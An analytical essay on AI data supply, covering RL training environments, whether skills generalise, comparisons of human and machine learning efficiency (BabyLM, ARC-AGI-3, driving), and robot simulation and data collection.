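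Environments also become less useful as a model improves. Once the model nearly always succeeds at a task, further attempts teach it little, so the developer has to commission a harder one, which fewer people are qualified to write.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers and tens of billions on compute. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because companies also use some of their compute to make data themselves, around 20% of it according to guesses the article cites. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write example solutions and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. He argues that this can still be profitable, because a company pays to teach a skill once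 and can then use it in billions of sessions.

More money may not quickly increase the supply of training environments. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise heavily limits this work. His company's environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Designing realistic attacks takes specialists, and he said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warned that developers who rush will "just produce slop". Recording experts at work would be quicker, but the Transformer article suggests that the recordings would be too unstructured for current training methods.

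McIntyre is well placed to know, but his evidence comes from one supplier in an unusually specialised field. There are many more accountants, for example, than expert attackers of AI systems. A supplier also benefits if customers think its product is scarce, and the rapid growth in spending suggests that the industry has been able to expand. Still, his account supports the claim that, in some fields, a developer with twice the budget could not immediately get twice as many good environments.

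### Whether skills carry over

Developers would need far fewer environments if training on one task improved a model at others. In early work on games, DeepMind hoped its Atari program would use what it had learned in one game to learn the next, but Ord recounts that training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He expects RL on language models to have a milder form of the same weakness, making models very capable in the areas developers choose but producing fewer unplanned abilities in other areas than pretraining did.

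Research from 2025 is more encouraging. Morris and colleagues cite Chu and colleagues, who found that RL generalised to unfamiliar kinds of task better than supervised training did, and Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that it caused less forgetting of earlier skills. Both findings compare RL with supervised training, so they don't show that RL on mathematics makes a model good at, say, law. Morris and colleagues also cite evidence from Rajani and colleagues that RL generally strengthens abilities a model already has rather than adding new ones, which would limit how far any improvement could spread.

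The Qwen model's average score on the six mathematics tests rose from 40% to 50% after RL on about 8,500 difficult mathematics problems, with only 13 numbers trained. A change that small can't store separate techniques for algebra and geometry, so it probably strengthened some general habit, such as working through a problem at greater length. But the tests included only mathematics questions with answers that a program could check.

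*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* takes a view closer to Ord's. It argues that RL greatly improves the chosen task and leaves others unchanged or slightly worse, and that pretraining doesn't generalise far either, and only appears to because internet text covers so many subjects. The market for training data fits this view, since companies would have less reason to pay for so many narrow tasks if skills carried over freely. They might still buy them, though, because direct practice is the fastest way to make a product reliable.

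## Are people more efficient learners than machines?

A language model needs up to a million times as much data as a person, by one count. In a controlled experiment, models needed three and a half times as many repetitions as people to learn the same facts, but fewer than people when the facts were in the prompt. These figures measure different things, and each comparison depends on what counts as data and what the learner already knew.

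### Counting words

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone who is awake 15 hours a day has about 100,000 waking hours by age 18, which makes 200 million words. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has seen about 100,000 times as many, and one trained on 200 trillion has seen about a million times as many. (Converting the words to tokens would lower both ratios by a quarter.)

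The psychologist Michael Frank reached a smaller ratio three years earlier in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), which estimated that GPT-3 and Chinchilla were trained on between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as people receive. Frank put the upper limit for the speech a person hears at about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and over 200 million by age 20. Heavy reading could bring the total to 400 million. Children who hear little speech get about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five.

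Patel's ratio is larger mainly because developers now use more text. The ratio therefore depends partly on how much text developers can afford to train on, and it would fall if they chose to train worse models. The extra text also gives models broader knowledge. No person knows as much law, chemistry and Portuguese as a frontier model does, and a ratio of word counts does not measure this difference.

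### Counting hours of driving

Driving allows a clearer comparison because people and machines both have to get a car safely through traffic. Patel estimates that a teenager practices for about 20 hours. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with the company's supervised driving system. Assuming average speeds of 25 miles an hour for Waymo and 30 for Tesla, which are rough guesses, that is about 8 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

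| Human experience | Waymo's road hours | Tesla's road hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 400,000 times as many | 17 million times as many |
| 90,000 waking hours by age 16 | 90 times as many | 3,700 times as many |

The second row is a fairer comparison because a 16-year-old already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. Patel says the gap on this basis is still at least a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Tesla's total fits this estimate, but Waymo's fits only if its simulated miles are included.

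Both totals probably overstate what the systems needed. A car that drives a mile autonomously can already drive, so much of the mileage came after the learning it is supposed to measure. The companies also don't have to train on every mile they record. On the human side of the comparison, newly licensed teenagers crash much more often than experienced drivers, but a company that wants to remove the driver has to be safer than those teenagers. The last improvements in safety depend on rare events, which take many miles to encounter.

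### What evolution could have supplied

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a new network starts with random parameters. Perhaps evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, and childhood is only the last stage of training.

Patel replies that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds two bits and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses a whole byte for each letter.) The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and storing even one bit for each would take over 12,000 gigabytes. The genome therefore can't specify the strength of every connection, and most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

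This rules out a large store of inherited facts, but not a strong prior. A few lines of code can make a network treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in a picture, which greatly reduces the number of pictures it needs to learn from. By this standard, 750 megabytes is a lot of room. Evolution could have used it for the brain's architecture, its learning rule or its reward functions.

Some evidence supports inherited architecture. Frank cites researchers who think infants are born expecting the world to contain objects, agents and events. The case for a better learning rule is weaker. The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each parameter of a network, but the alternatives neuroscientists have proposed don't outperform it on computers.

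Patel reports that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the brain's loss functions, which determine what the brain tries to get right, to be evolution's more important discovery. Curiosity is a plausible example. DeepMind's Agent57, a 2020 program that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the human reference score on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. These included *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that ordinary methods seldom find any. But Agent57 needed tens of billions of game frames, so curiosity alone does not make a program learn as efficiently as a person.

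### How much prior knowledge is worth in a game

Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people by making a game in which they could use less of it. They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes and a key, then made versions that hid familiar cues. Some versions replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks or used a busy background to conceal which surfaces would hold the player. Another rotated the game by 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways. People finished the original in under two minutes. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes, moved almost at random and often resorted to memorising sequences of moves.

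Knowing what a ladder or a key is for was therefore worth at least a factor of ten in this game. The players also kept deeper assumptions that the researchers couldn't remove, such as that objects continue to exist and that actions have causes. Removing most of these cues had little effect on a curiosity-driven RL program tested on a smaller game of the same kind, because the program had never used them. The experiment can't separate what people inherited from what they learned as children.

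Tsividis and colleagues (2021) did the reverse by giving human assumptions to a machine. They built into their program the assumptions that a game consists of objects that obey simple physics and that some of these objects are agents with goals. The program learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did, within minutes of play. This suggests that much of people's advantage in such games comes from their prior assumptions rather than from a special way of learning. But the program was not a neural network. The researchers had also written assumptions that suited the games, and nobody knows how to write equally good ones for a kitchen or a motorway.

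### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch the world, which a count of words leaves out. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated from recordings of guinea pig cells that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, one eye delivers about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits over the roughly 200 million seconds that a child is awake before age 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at 3 bits per token, contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this estimate, the child has received about 17 times as much data as the model.

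Patel puts the same experience at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still at least a hundred times less than a frontier model gets. The two estimates differ so much because sight is extremely repetitive. An hour of looking at a classroom wall produces billions of bits from the retina but almost no new information, and nobody has a good way to count only what is new.

Blind people provide better evidence than either calculation. Most sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully capable adults. Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing before she was two and later graduated from college. The amount of sensory data therefore explains little about why people learn so efficiently.

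Experience of the world may still matter despite these cases. A blind child can still drop a spoon to see what happens. A learner that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them, as with the engineer testing plastic. Children also get answers from people who notice their misunderstandings. Frank lists this kind of interaction as a third possible explanation, alongside evolution and the senses.

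### What brain size adds

Larger networks learn more from the same text. Patel estimates that a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is a crude assumption, the brain has at least 20 times as many.

Under the Chinchilla law, making a network larger saves only a little data. A network 25 times the compute-optimal size would reach the same loss with about 4.5 times less text, and the limit derived earlier is a saving of less than tenfold. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. But the law describes one way of training, and nobody has tested ensembles and strong regularisation in a network the size of a brain.

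Network size may matter more for cars, because the network has to run on a computer inside the vehicle. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters stored at four bits each. That is several thousand times fewer than the brain's synapses. A small network may need much more data to reach a given level of safety, and it may be unable to reach some levels. Part of the gap in driving could therefore reflect the price and power consumption of chips, which a better learning algorithm wouldn't necessarily change.

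### Language models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, avoids some of these problems by limiting the data. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers test what it has learned. Since 2025 they have also limited how much a model can repeat its training data. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the 2026 rules allow a model in the larger track to process a billion words in total, or ten passes through the full 100 million.

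The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The keys on the table are mine" and "The keys on the table is mine". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results across the contests and related experiments. The best score was 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for those trained on 100 million, while individual people score close to 90%. By age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, children process syntax much as adults do.

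On BLiMP, the gap between people and machines is small. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A model can evidently learn ordinary English grammar without trillions of words.

The small models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Children learn this rule even though very few sentences they hear reveal it. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on such questions, and more text did not help. In the 2025 contest, the models also scored close to chance on a test of basic knowledge about the world.

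The best BLiMP scores also slightly overstate how much can be learned from the words a child hears. A third of the winning model's data came from Cosmopedia, a collection of articles and stories written by a much larger language model. The contest that year also let models train on the same text any number of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organisers argued that people can revisit what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify treating memory as equivalent to repeated training.

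The contest has also tested several ideas about why children learn so well, with little success:

- *Easy material first.* Many entrants ordered their text from simple to difficult. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, this did not generally help, although one 2024 team gained by having its model predict nouns and verbs before other kinds of word.
- *Speech addressed to children.* GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on that much Wikipedia text, Bazin and colleagues note.
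- *Pictures.* No entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only one in 2025 did not either.
- *Conversation.* In a 2025 track, a larger model could give feedback on what the small one wrote. The winner scored 54.4 on the language tasks and the organisers' example 54.1, while the best model that simply read text scored 63.0.

These results don't show that the ideas are wrong about children, because the experiments used a language model's corrections in place of a parent's and captioned photographs in place of everyday experience, and both are poor substitutes. They do suggest that making the data more childlike is not enough to make current networks learn like children. Bazin and colleagues infer that the two kinds of learner work differently. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the first contest, are more positive and think it demonstrated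 that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning.

Progress has been uneven. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word text track beat the organisers' versions of the previous year's winner. The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) report a score 11 points above their baseline, which put them first in that track when they submitted. They used a larger network, gave it single characters as input, and trained it on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. Because the language model had been trained on far more text than any child encounters, the result is more informative about how much such a model can help train another than about learning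 from scratch.

### Teaching people and models the same facts

A network trained on limited text still starts with random parameters. A trained model should learn more efficiently, since it already has a lot of prior knowledge. Patel argues that even trained models learn inefficiently, because developers need hundreds of experts to teach a model a skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

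Han and McClelland compared people and language models directly in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025). They invented a ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess, which placed, for example, Lincoln above Einstein and Einstein above Roosevelt. People and models answered true-or-false questions about neighbours in the ranking and then received the correct answers. They were then tested on reversed statements ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln" after learning only "Lincoln is better than Einstein") and on comparisons between Americans further apart in the ranking. All five Americans were already familiar to the 72 human participants and to the three models, which each had about 70 billion parameters.

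The researchers taught the models facts in two ways. One was fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, which changed the models' parameters. The other was putting the facts and answers in the prompt, which left the parameters unchanged.

| Learner | Repetitions to exceed 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 10 |
| Models, fine-tuning | 35 |
| Models, facts in the prompt | 2 |

The factor of 3.5 between people and fine-tuned models is much smaller than the ratios for words and miles. People and models differed more in how well they could use the facts. Fine-tuned models remembered every statement they had studied, but did no better than guessing on reversed statements. Overall they scored 73% to 79% on the test, depending on whether the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as one might expect, or below him. People scored 86% to 90%. Models given the facts in the prompt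 did better than fine-tuned models but worse than people.

Without being told to, the most successful people had combined the separate facts into a single ordered list, and could read every answer off it. A Llama model had not made such a list itself, but it also answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put one in the prompt.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers excluded the 18 people who failed to learn the facts, which raises the human average on the test. The speed of fine-tuning depends on settings such as the learning rate. The models date from 2024, and later models trained with RL to reason at length before answering might well write down the list on their own.

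### Learning within a prompt

In-context learning, or learning from the prompt, is the best evidence that machines can learn efficiently. If a prompt contains "zib, zibbo; tal, talbo; mer", a model will probably continue with "merbo" after only two examples. Current models can also use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its manual once, or follow the conventions of a company's code after seeing a few files. Pretraining has put much of the model's prior probability on the kinds of rules that people use, so a few examples are enough to pick one out.

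The ability to learn from a prompt takes a lot of data to acquire. Charpentier and colleagues report that when the BabyLM organisers tried to test small models with prompts, the models had seen too little training data for robust in-context learning. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that a network needs 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training before it develops the parts that find an earlier match in the text and copy what followed it. That is about 10 to 20 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. A model's efficient learning within a prompt is thus the result of very inefficient learning beforehand. However, a developer has to do this training only once, and every later user benefits.

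ARC-AGI-3 compares this kind of learning with people's on unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that designs such tests, released it in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score for a completed level compares the number of actions the AI system took with the number a strong first-time human player took:

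score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Because this rule severely penalises blind trial and error, the test comes unusually close to measuring sample efficiency directly.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score at launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. The foundation then published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). They differ because each used a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

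If Astra had performed equally well on every level, 62.7% would mean that it used about 26% more actions than the human player, and 99.9% would mean practically the same number. Either result is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems can't learn something new from a little experience. The gap also suggests that how efficiently a system learns within a prompt depends heavily on how it keeps track of what it has already tried.

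The games have simple graphics, actions that take little time or effort, and rules designed to be discoverable. The score counts actions, not how much the model computes between them, so a system can do well by thinking for a long time about each move. The foundation keeps the test games private, but developers can still train models on similar ones, and OpenAI has not said how much practice Astra had on such games. A person taking the test has usually had none, though years of playing other games help.

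### Three conclusions from the same gap

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms might inform AI, concludes that much better learning algorithms remain to be discovered. He guesses that training a human-level AI from scratch could take just one consumer graphics card. He argues that if people needed less practice than machines to learn to drive only because of their prior experience, a developer could let a general learning program spend 18 simulated years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He thinks companies would already have done this if any known algorithm were capable of it.

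Byrnes also doubts that repetition and imagined practice make the comparison fairer. A program might learn the rules of chess from only a few real games, but if it then plays 40 million games internally, a description of how it learns should still include them. People have little time for anything similar, since someone replaying a memory isn't paying attention to much else. Current programs that need little distinct data often process a lot of it in total.

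Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short AI forecasts, draws nearly the opposite practical conclusion. Bouchard regards fast learning as essential to general intelligence and puts the chance of AI with that ability by the end of 2032 below 0.1%, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Bouchard says, for example, that AlphaStar took over 2,500 times as long as a professional to learn StarCraft II, but that figure assumes 60,000 years of self-play. With the 13,000 years given earlier, the ratio is about 570. The argument is more persuasive for work such as psychotherapy, where privacy keeps almost all the useful data out of reach. But Bouchard wrote in late 2025, before models learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 with nearly as few actions as people, and a probability below 0.1% leaves very little room for such progress.

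Most of the gap may also come from unfair comparisons, and known methods such as world models, replay and larger networks could close much of the rest. If so, no major ingredient is missing, but closing the gap would take more than a single graphics card, because most methods that save data use more compute. The experiments on repetition, ensembles and world models generally fit this pattern. They don't show that the methods would work outside games and small collections of text, where nobody has yet combined them at scale.

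Byrnes's driving test could help decide between these views, but nobody has run it. If a program passed using a data centre, that would show that known methods are nearly sufficient. If it passed on one graphics card, Byrnes would be right about the algorithms. If programs repeatedly failed despite plenty of compute, that would support Bouchard's view that researchers are missing something fundamental.

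## Simulated and real experience in robots and vehicles

The rules of chess gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator, but any simulator of a kitchen or a busy junction is an approximation. Simulated practice can replace real practice only if the skill still works where the simulator differs from reality.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, separate two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. For the physics, they define it as

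G = average of D(T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a))

Here, s is a situation the robot meets in reality and a is the action it takes. T_sim and T_real are what happens next in the simulator and in the real world, and D measures how far apart they are. A similar formula covers sensor readings. A policy is the trained program that chooses the robot's actions. The performance gap is |J_sim − J_real|, where J is the average total reward the policy earns in each environment.

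Developers care mainly about the performance gap, which can be large even when the simulator is nearly right. Suppose a robot lifts a 300-gram glass (about 2.9 newtons) between two fingers. Friction can support at most 2μF, where F is the force of the squeeze and μ is the friction coefficient. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, a squeeze of 3.5 newtons is enough. If the real glass is wet and μ is 0.3, the same squeeze supports only 2.1 newtons and the glass falls, even if everything else in the simulation is exact.

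Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and an object can alternate between sticking and slipping. Most simulators keep the calculation fast by using rigid bodies that touch at a few points and follow simplified laws of friction. Motors are also hard to simulate. A simulated motor usually delivers the requested force at once, but a real one lags, weakens as the battery drains, and receives its commands through filters that the manufacturer may not disclose.

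Simulated sensors lack many of the flaws of real ones. Many simulators leave out lens flare and the distortion caused by fast camera motion. They often add random noise that is independent from one reading to the next, whereas a real depth camera tends to fail in the same places, such as the edges of objects. A policy can learn to average out independent noise, but averaging doesn't help with a reading that is always missing.

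Human behaviour is even harder to simulate, because there are no equations to approximate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators typically reduce people to simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions. A robot that trains among simulated people who always step aside may learn to rely on them doing so.

### Matching and randomising the simulator

The first remedy is to measure the real system and adjust the simulator until the two agree, which engineers call system identification. They send the same commands to the robot and the simulator, record both, and tune masses, friction and delays to reduce the replay error:

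error = (1/T) × Σ ‖s_sim,t − s_real,t‖²

This is the average squared distance between the simulated and real positions over T time steps. Engineers can also make the robot easier to match in simulation, for example by having it use depth readings instead of colour pictures or move slowly enough that small delays don't matter.

Matching works best for the robot itself, which engineers have time to measure. They can't measure every glass the robot will pick up, so the second remedy, domain randomisation, varies whatever they don't know. In each simulated attempt, the program picks new values for friction, weight, lighting, delays and so on. If the range is wide enough, the real world may be just one more variation to the policy.

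In the glass example, a developer might vary μ between 0.2 and 0.8. A policy that always squeezes hard enough for the lowest value needs about 7.4 newtons, which could crush a paper cup. A policy with memory can do better by starting gently and tightening its grip if the object slips. Randomisation therefore tends to make a policy more cautious, or more adaptive if it can use what it has just observed.

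### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known test of these remedies is a robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained both the policy and the network that interpreted the camera images entirely in simulation. Ordinary software calculated which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn to turn them without dropping the cube.

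The team first matched the simulated hand to the real one. The two end joints of each finger bent together in the simulator but not in recordings of the real hand, so the team added a simulated tendon and pulleys. It did not try to match the friction inside the cube and instead used automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a single environment and widens the range of variation as the policy succeeds.

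Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. The policy accumulated about 13,000 simulated years of experience, roughly as much as AlphaStar needed for StarCraft II. The team then ran ten trials on the real hand. In six, the best policy completed enough moves to solve a cube that needs 15 face turns, and in two of them it completed enough for the hardest possible scramble, which needs 26 quarter turns. Those trials used a cube with sensors inside that reported the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the hand completed enough moves for the 15-turn scramble in two trials and for the hardest scramble in none. Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

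Without randomisation, the vision network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation but by 129° on real pictures. Random guesses would be wrong by about 127° on average, so the network had learned nothing that worked outside the simulator. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real pictures.

An easier task, rotating a plain block to a series of target positions, showed how little a simulated score can reveal. The maximum was 50 successes in a row:

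| Randomisation | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by people, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first policy looked slightly better than the second until the team tried them on the physical hand. The match between simulation and robot also goes out of date. When the researchers reran a policy from an earlier project, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, presumably because they had since modified the hand.

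The policy's memory seems to have helped. In simulated tests, the policy took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds after some practice, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory. It had learned to work out a cube's properties while handling it.

OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said in 2021 that a lack of data had held the work back, while other fields had plenty.

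### Correcting the simulator with real data

A third remedy is to learn the simulator's mistakes. If f is the simulator's prediction of the next state, a small network r can learn the correction from real recordings:

next state = f(s, a) + r(s, a)

The network needs much less data than a complete model of the world would, because f already covers most of the physics. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a version for racing drones in which the network learned the air forces that a standard aerodynamic formula missed. In other projects, researchers mixed real and simulated attempts during training, or gave less weight to simulated attempts where the simulator didn't match reality.

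The fourth remedy is to build the simulator from recordings. In one approach, a program reconstructs the shapes in a scene from video, works out which parts move, estimates their physical properties, and loads the result into an ordinary physics simulator. Video shows shape and colour much better than weight or friction, so its estimates of physical properties are the weak point. The other approach is a world model like Dreamer 4's, which has no separate laws of physics.

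Einsia AI (2026) used the first approach to turn robot videos into 10,807 simulated tasks. The company reports in a press release that training on about 17,000 attempts at these tasks raised a model's success rate on 500 other simulated tasks from 0.8% to 21.2%. It also mentions supporting experiments on a real robot arm. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects training in this kind of simulator to become the normal second stage of robot training, after imitation of human recordings, much as RL follows pretraining in language models.

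### Why walking transfers better than handling

Walking is the clearest success for simulation. A single graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once. Four thousand robots moving at normal speed collect about five and a half months of experience in an hour, and simulators can run faster than real time. Four-legged robots trained this way have walked across rough ground, and more recently two-legged robots have walked too. Drones trained in simulation have beaten human racing champions.

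Several features of walking make this possible. The most important object in the simulation is the robot's own body, which engineers can measure. Contact happens mainly at a few points, where the feet meet the ground. A foot that lands a centimetre off target usually does no harm, and the policy can correct the error on the next step. Contact is even simpler in flying, because a drone in the air touches nothing solid.

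Handling objects lacks most of these advantages. Each new object has its own shape, weight and surface, and many bend or spill. Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Goldberg considers simulation notoriously unreliable for this kind of work. Developers also have to build the simulated objects and scenes. A few types of artificial terrain can prepare a robot for many kinds of ground, but a simulated kitchen needs cupboards that open and food that behaves realistically.

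The difference is one of degree. The skills OpenAI's robot hand learned in simulation did transfer, though imperfectly, and Aljalbout and colleagues cite successful transfers in assembly and two-armed tasks. In *Practice Makes Precise*, written for the chip company Nvidia, Docca (2026) reports that researchers now use simulation to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. These parts are mostly standard, so an engineer can model them closely, which is harder to do for a drawer full of unfamiliar clothes.

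### The 100,000-year data gap

If simulation can't supply enough experience of handling objects, developers need to record it in the real world. The traditional method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. Goldberg estimated that the text and pictures used to train a large vision-language model would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of held about one year of data and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take another 100,000 years.

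The first number is reasonable. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. The conclusion also assumes that robots need as many hours of experience as language models need of text, which nobody has established, and that collection never speeds up, though it already has.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of data, with over 10,000 more arriving each week. Five months later, Generalist's *GEN-1* reported over 500,000 hours. Xiaomi (2026) reported 100,000 hours of recordings in July, and Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) gives about 436,000 hours for GR00T 2, which Nvidia presented in November.

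| Model | Hours of people working, without a robot | Hours of robots |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) | None | About 10,000 |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | Over 500,000 | None in pretraining; about 1 for each new task |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (July 2026) | 100,000 | Over 7,200 of the company's own, in real homes, plus public data |
| GR00T 2 (November 2026) | 412,914 | 23,500 |

Half a million hours is 57 years. A company that collects 10,000 hours a week adds 59 years of recordings every year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled annually, it would take about 11 years, but this assumes a decade of uninterrupted growth in a business that has to equip and pay people to do physical work.

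Most of the growth came from recording people instead of robots. The largest total in the column for robots alone is 23,500 hours, less than three times Goldberg's figure. The companies also counted the hours themselves, and an hour in one dataset may be far more varied than an hour in another. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data from machines that have sorted over 100 million packages. The data has improved its sorting and helped it develop a machine for stacking packages, but another 22 years of sorting data would not teach a robot to fold laundry.

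Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, then collecting data while they work. He has a commercial interest in this strategy, but its practical advantage is that customers pay for the data collection.

### People as a substitute for robots

Recording people is cheaper because they already know how to do the work and no robot is needed. The two main methods are to have people wear a head camera while they work normally, or to have them use handheld grippers that resemble a robot's and record their own position. Xiaomi relied on grippers, while Nvidia used 402,730 hours of head-camera video and 10,184 hours of gripper recordings.

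A video doesn't show how hard a person presses or which motor commands would produce the same movement in a robot. Goldberg also objects that programs cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from ordinary video. Handheld grippers avoid much of this problem. A head camera at least shows the hands up close and from roughly the right angle, unlike most of the video on YouTube, which Goldberg estimates at 35,000 years.

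Nvidia's model partly works around the missing commands by predicting the next few seconds of video together with the movements that would produce it. The model can learn to predict video from footage that has no record of the movements. A small amount of robot data then connects the predictions to a particular machine.

According to Infobae, Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. It succeeded in 40% of attempts without a demonstration, 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five, which together took less than three minutes. But Nvidia chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already succeeded more than 80% of the time after five demonstrations, so the 95% is partly a result of that selection. The model also had no sense of touch and sometimes missed small errors, such as a half-turned screw.

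Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports that the model averaged 59% on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The model received the demonstration as a prompt, without any change to its parameters, which resembles how language models learn within a prompt. Further training on five minutes of data for each task, about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%.

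One result in the same report also suggests a less demanding use for simulators. The team recorded some demonstrations entirely in simulation and gave them to the model as prompts. The real robot then performed the tasks, although the model had seen no simulated data in pretraining. A demonstration only has to show what to do. The model learns about real friction and weight elsewhere, so errors in the simulated physics matter less than they would if it had learned the whole skill in simulation.

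These methods have not yet produced a robot that can do open-ended work. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that a person can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended tasks. The person uses the same motors and cameras as the learned policy, so the hardware cannot be the main obstacle for any task a person can do through the robot.

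### Whether robot data follows a scaling law

Generalist fitted its results with the formula

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and L is the model's error in predicting the next movement after further training on a particular task. D_c and α are fitted constants. Models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving as the data grew, while one with 1 billion stopped improving early. Xiaomi also reports that its prediction error fell steadily with more data and larger models. Both companies measured prediction error on their own recordings.

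The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that the error falls toward zero as data grows. It has no equivalent of E, the term in the Chinchilla law for error that no amount of data can remove. Some error will remain because people pick up the same cup in different ways, and no model can predict exactly which way the next person will choose.

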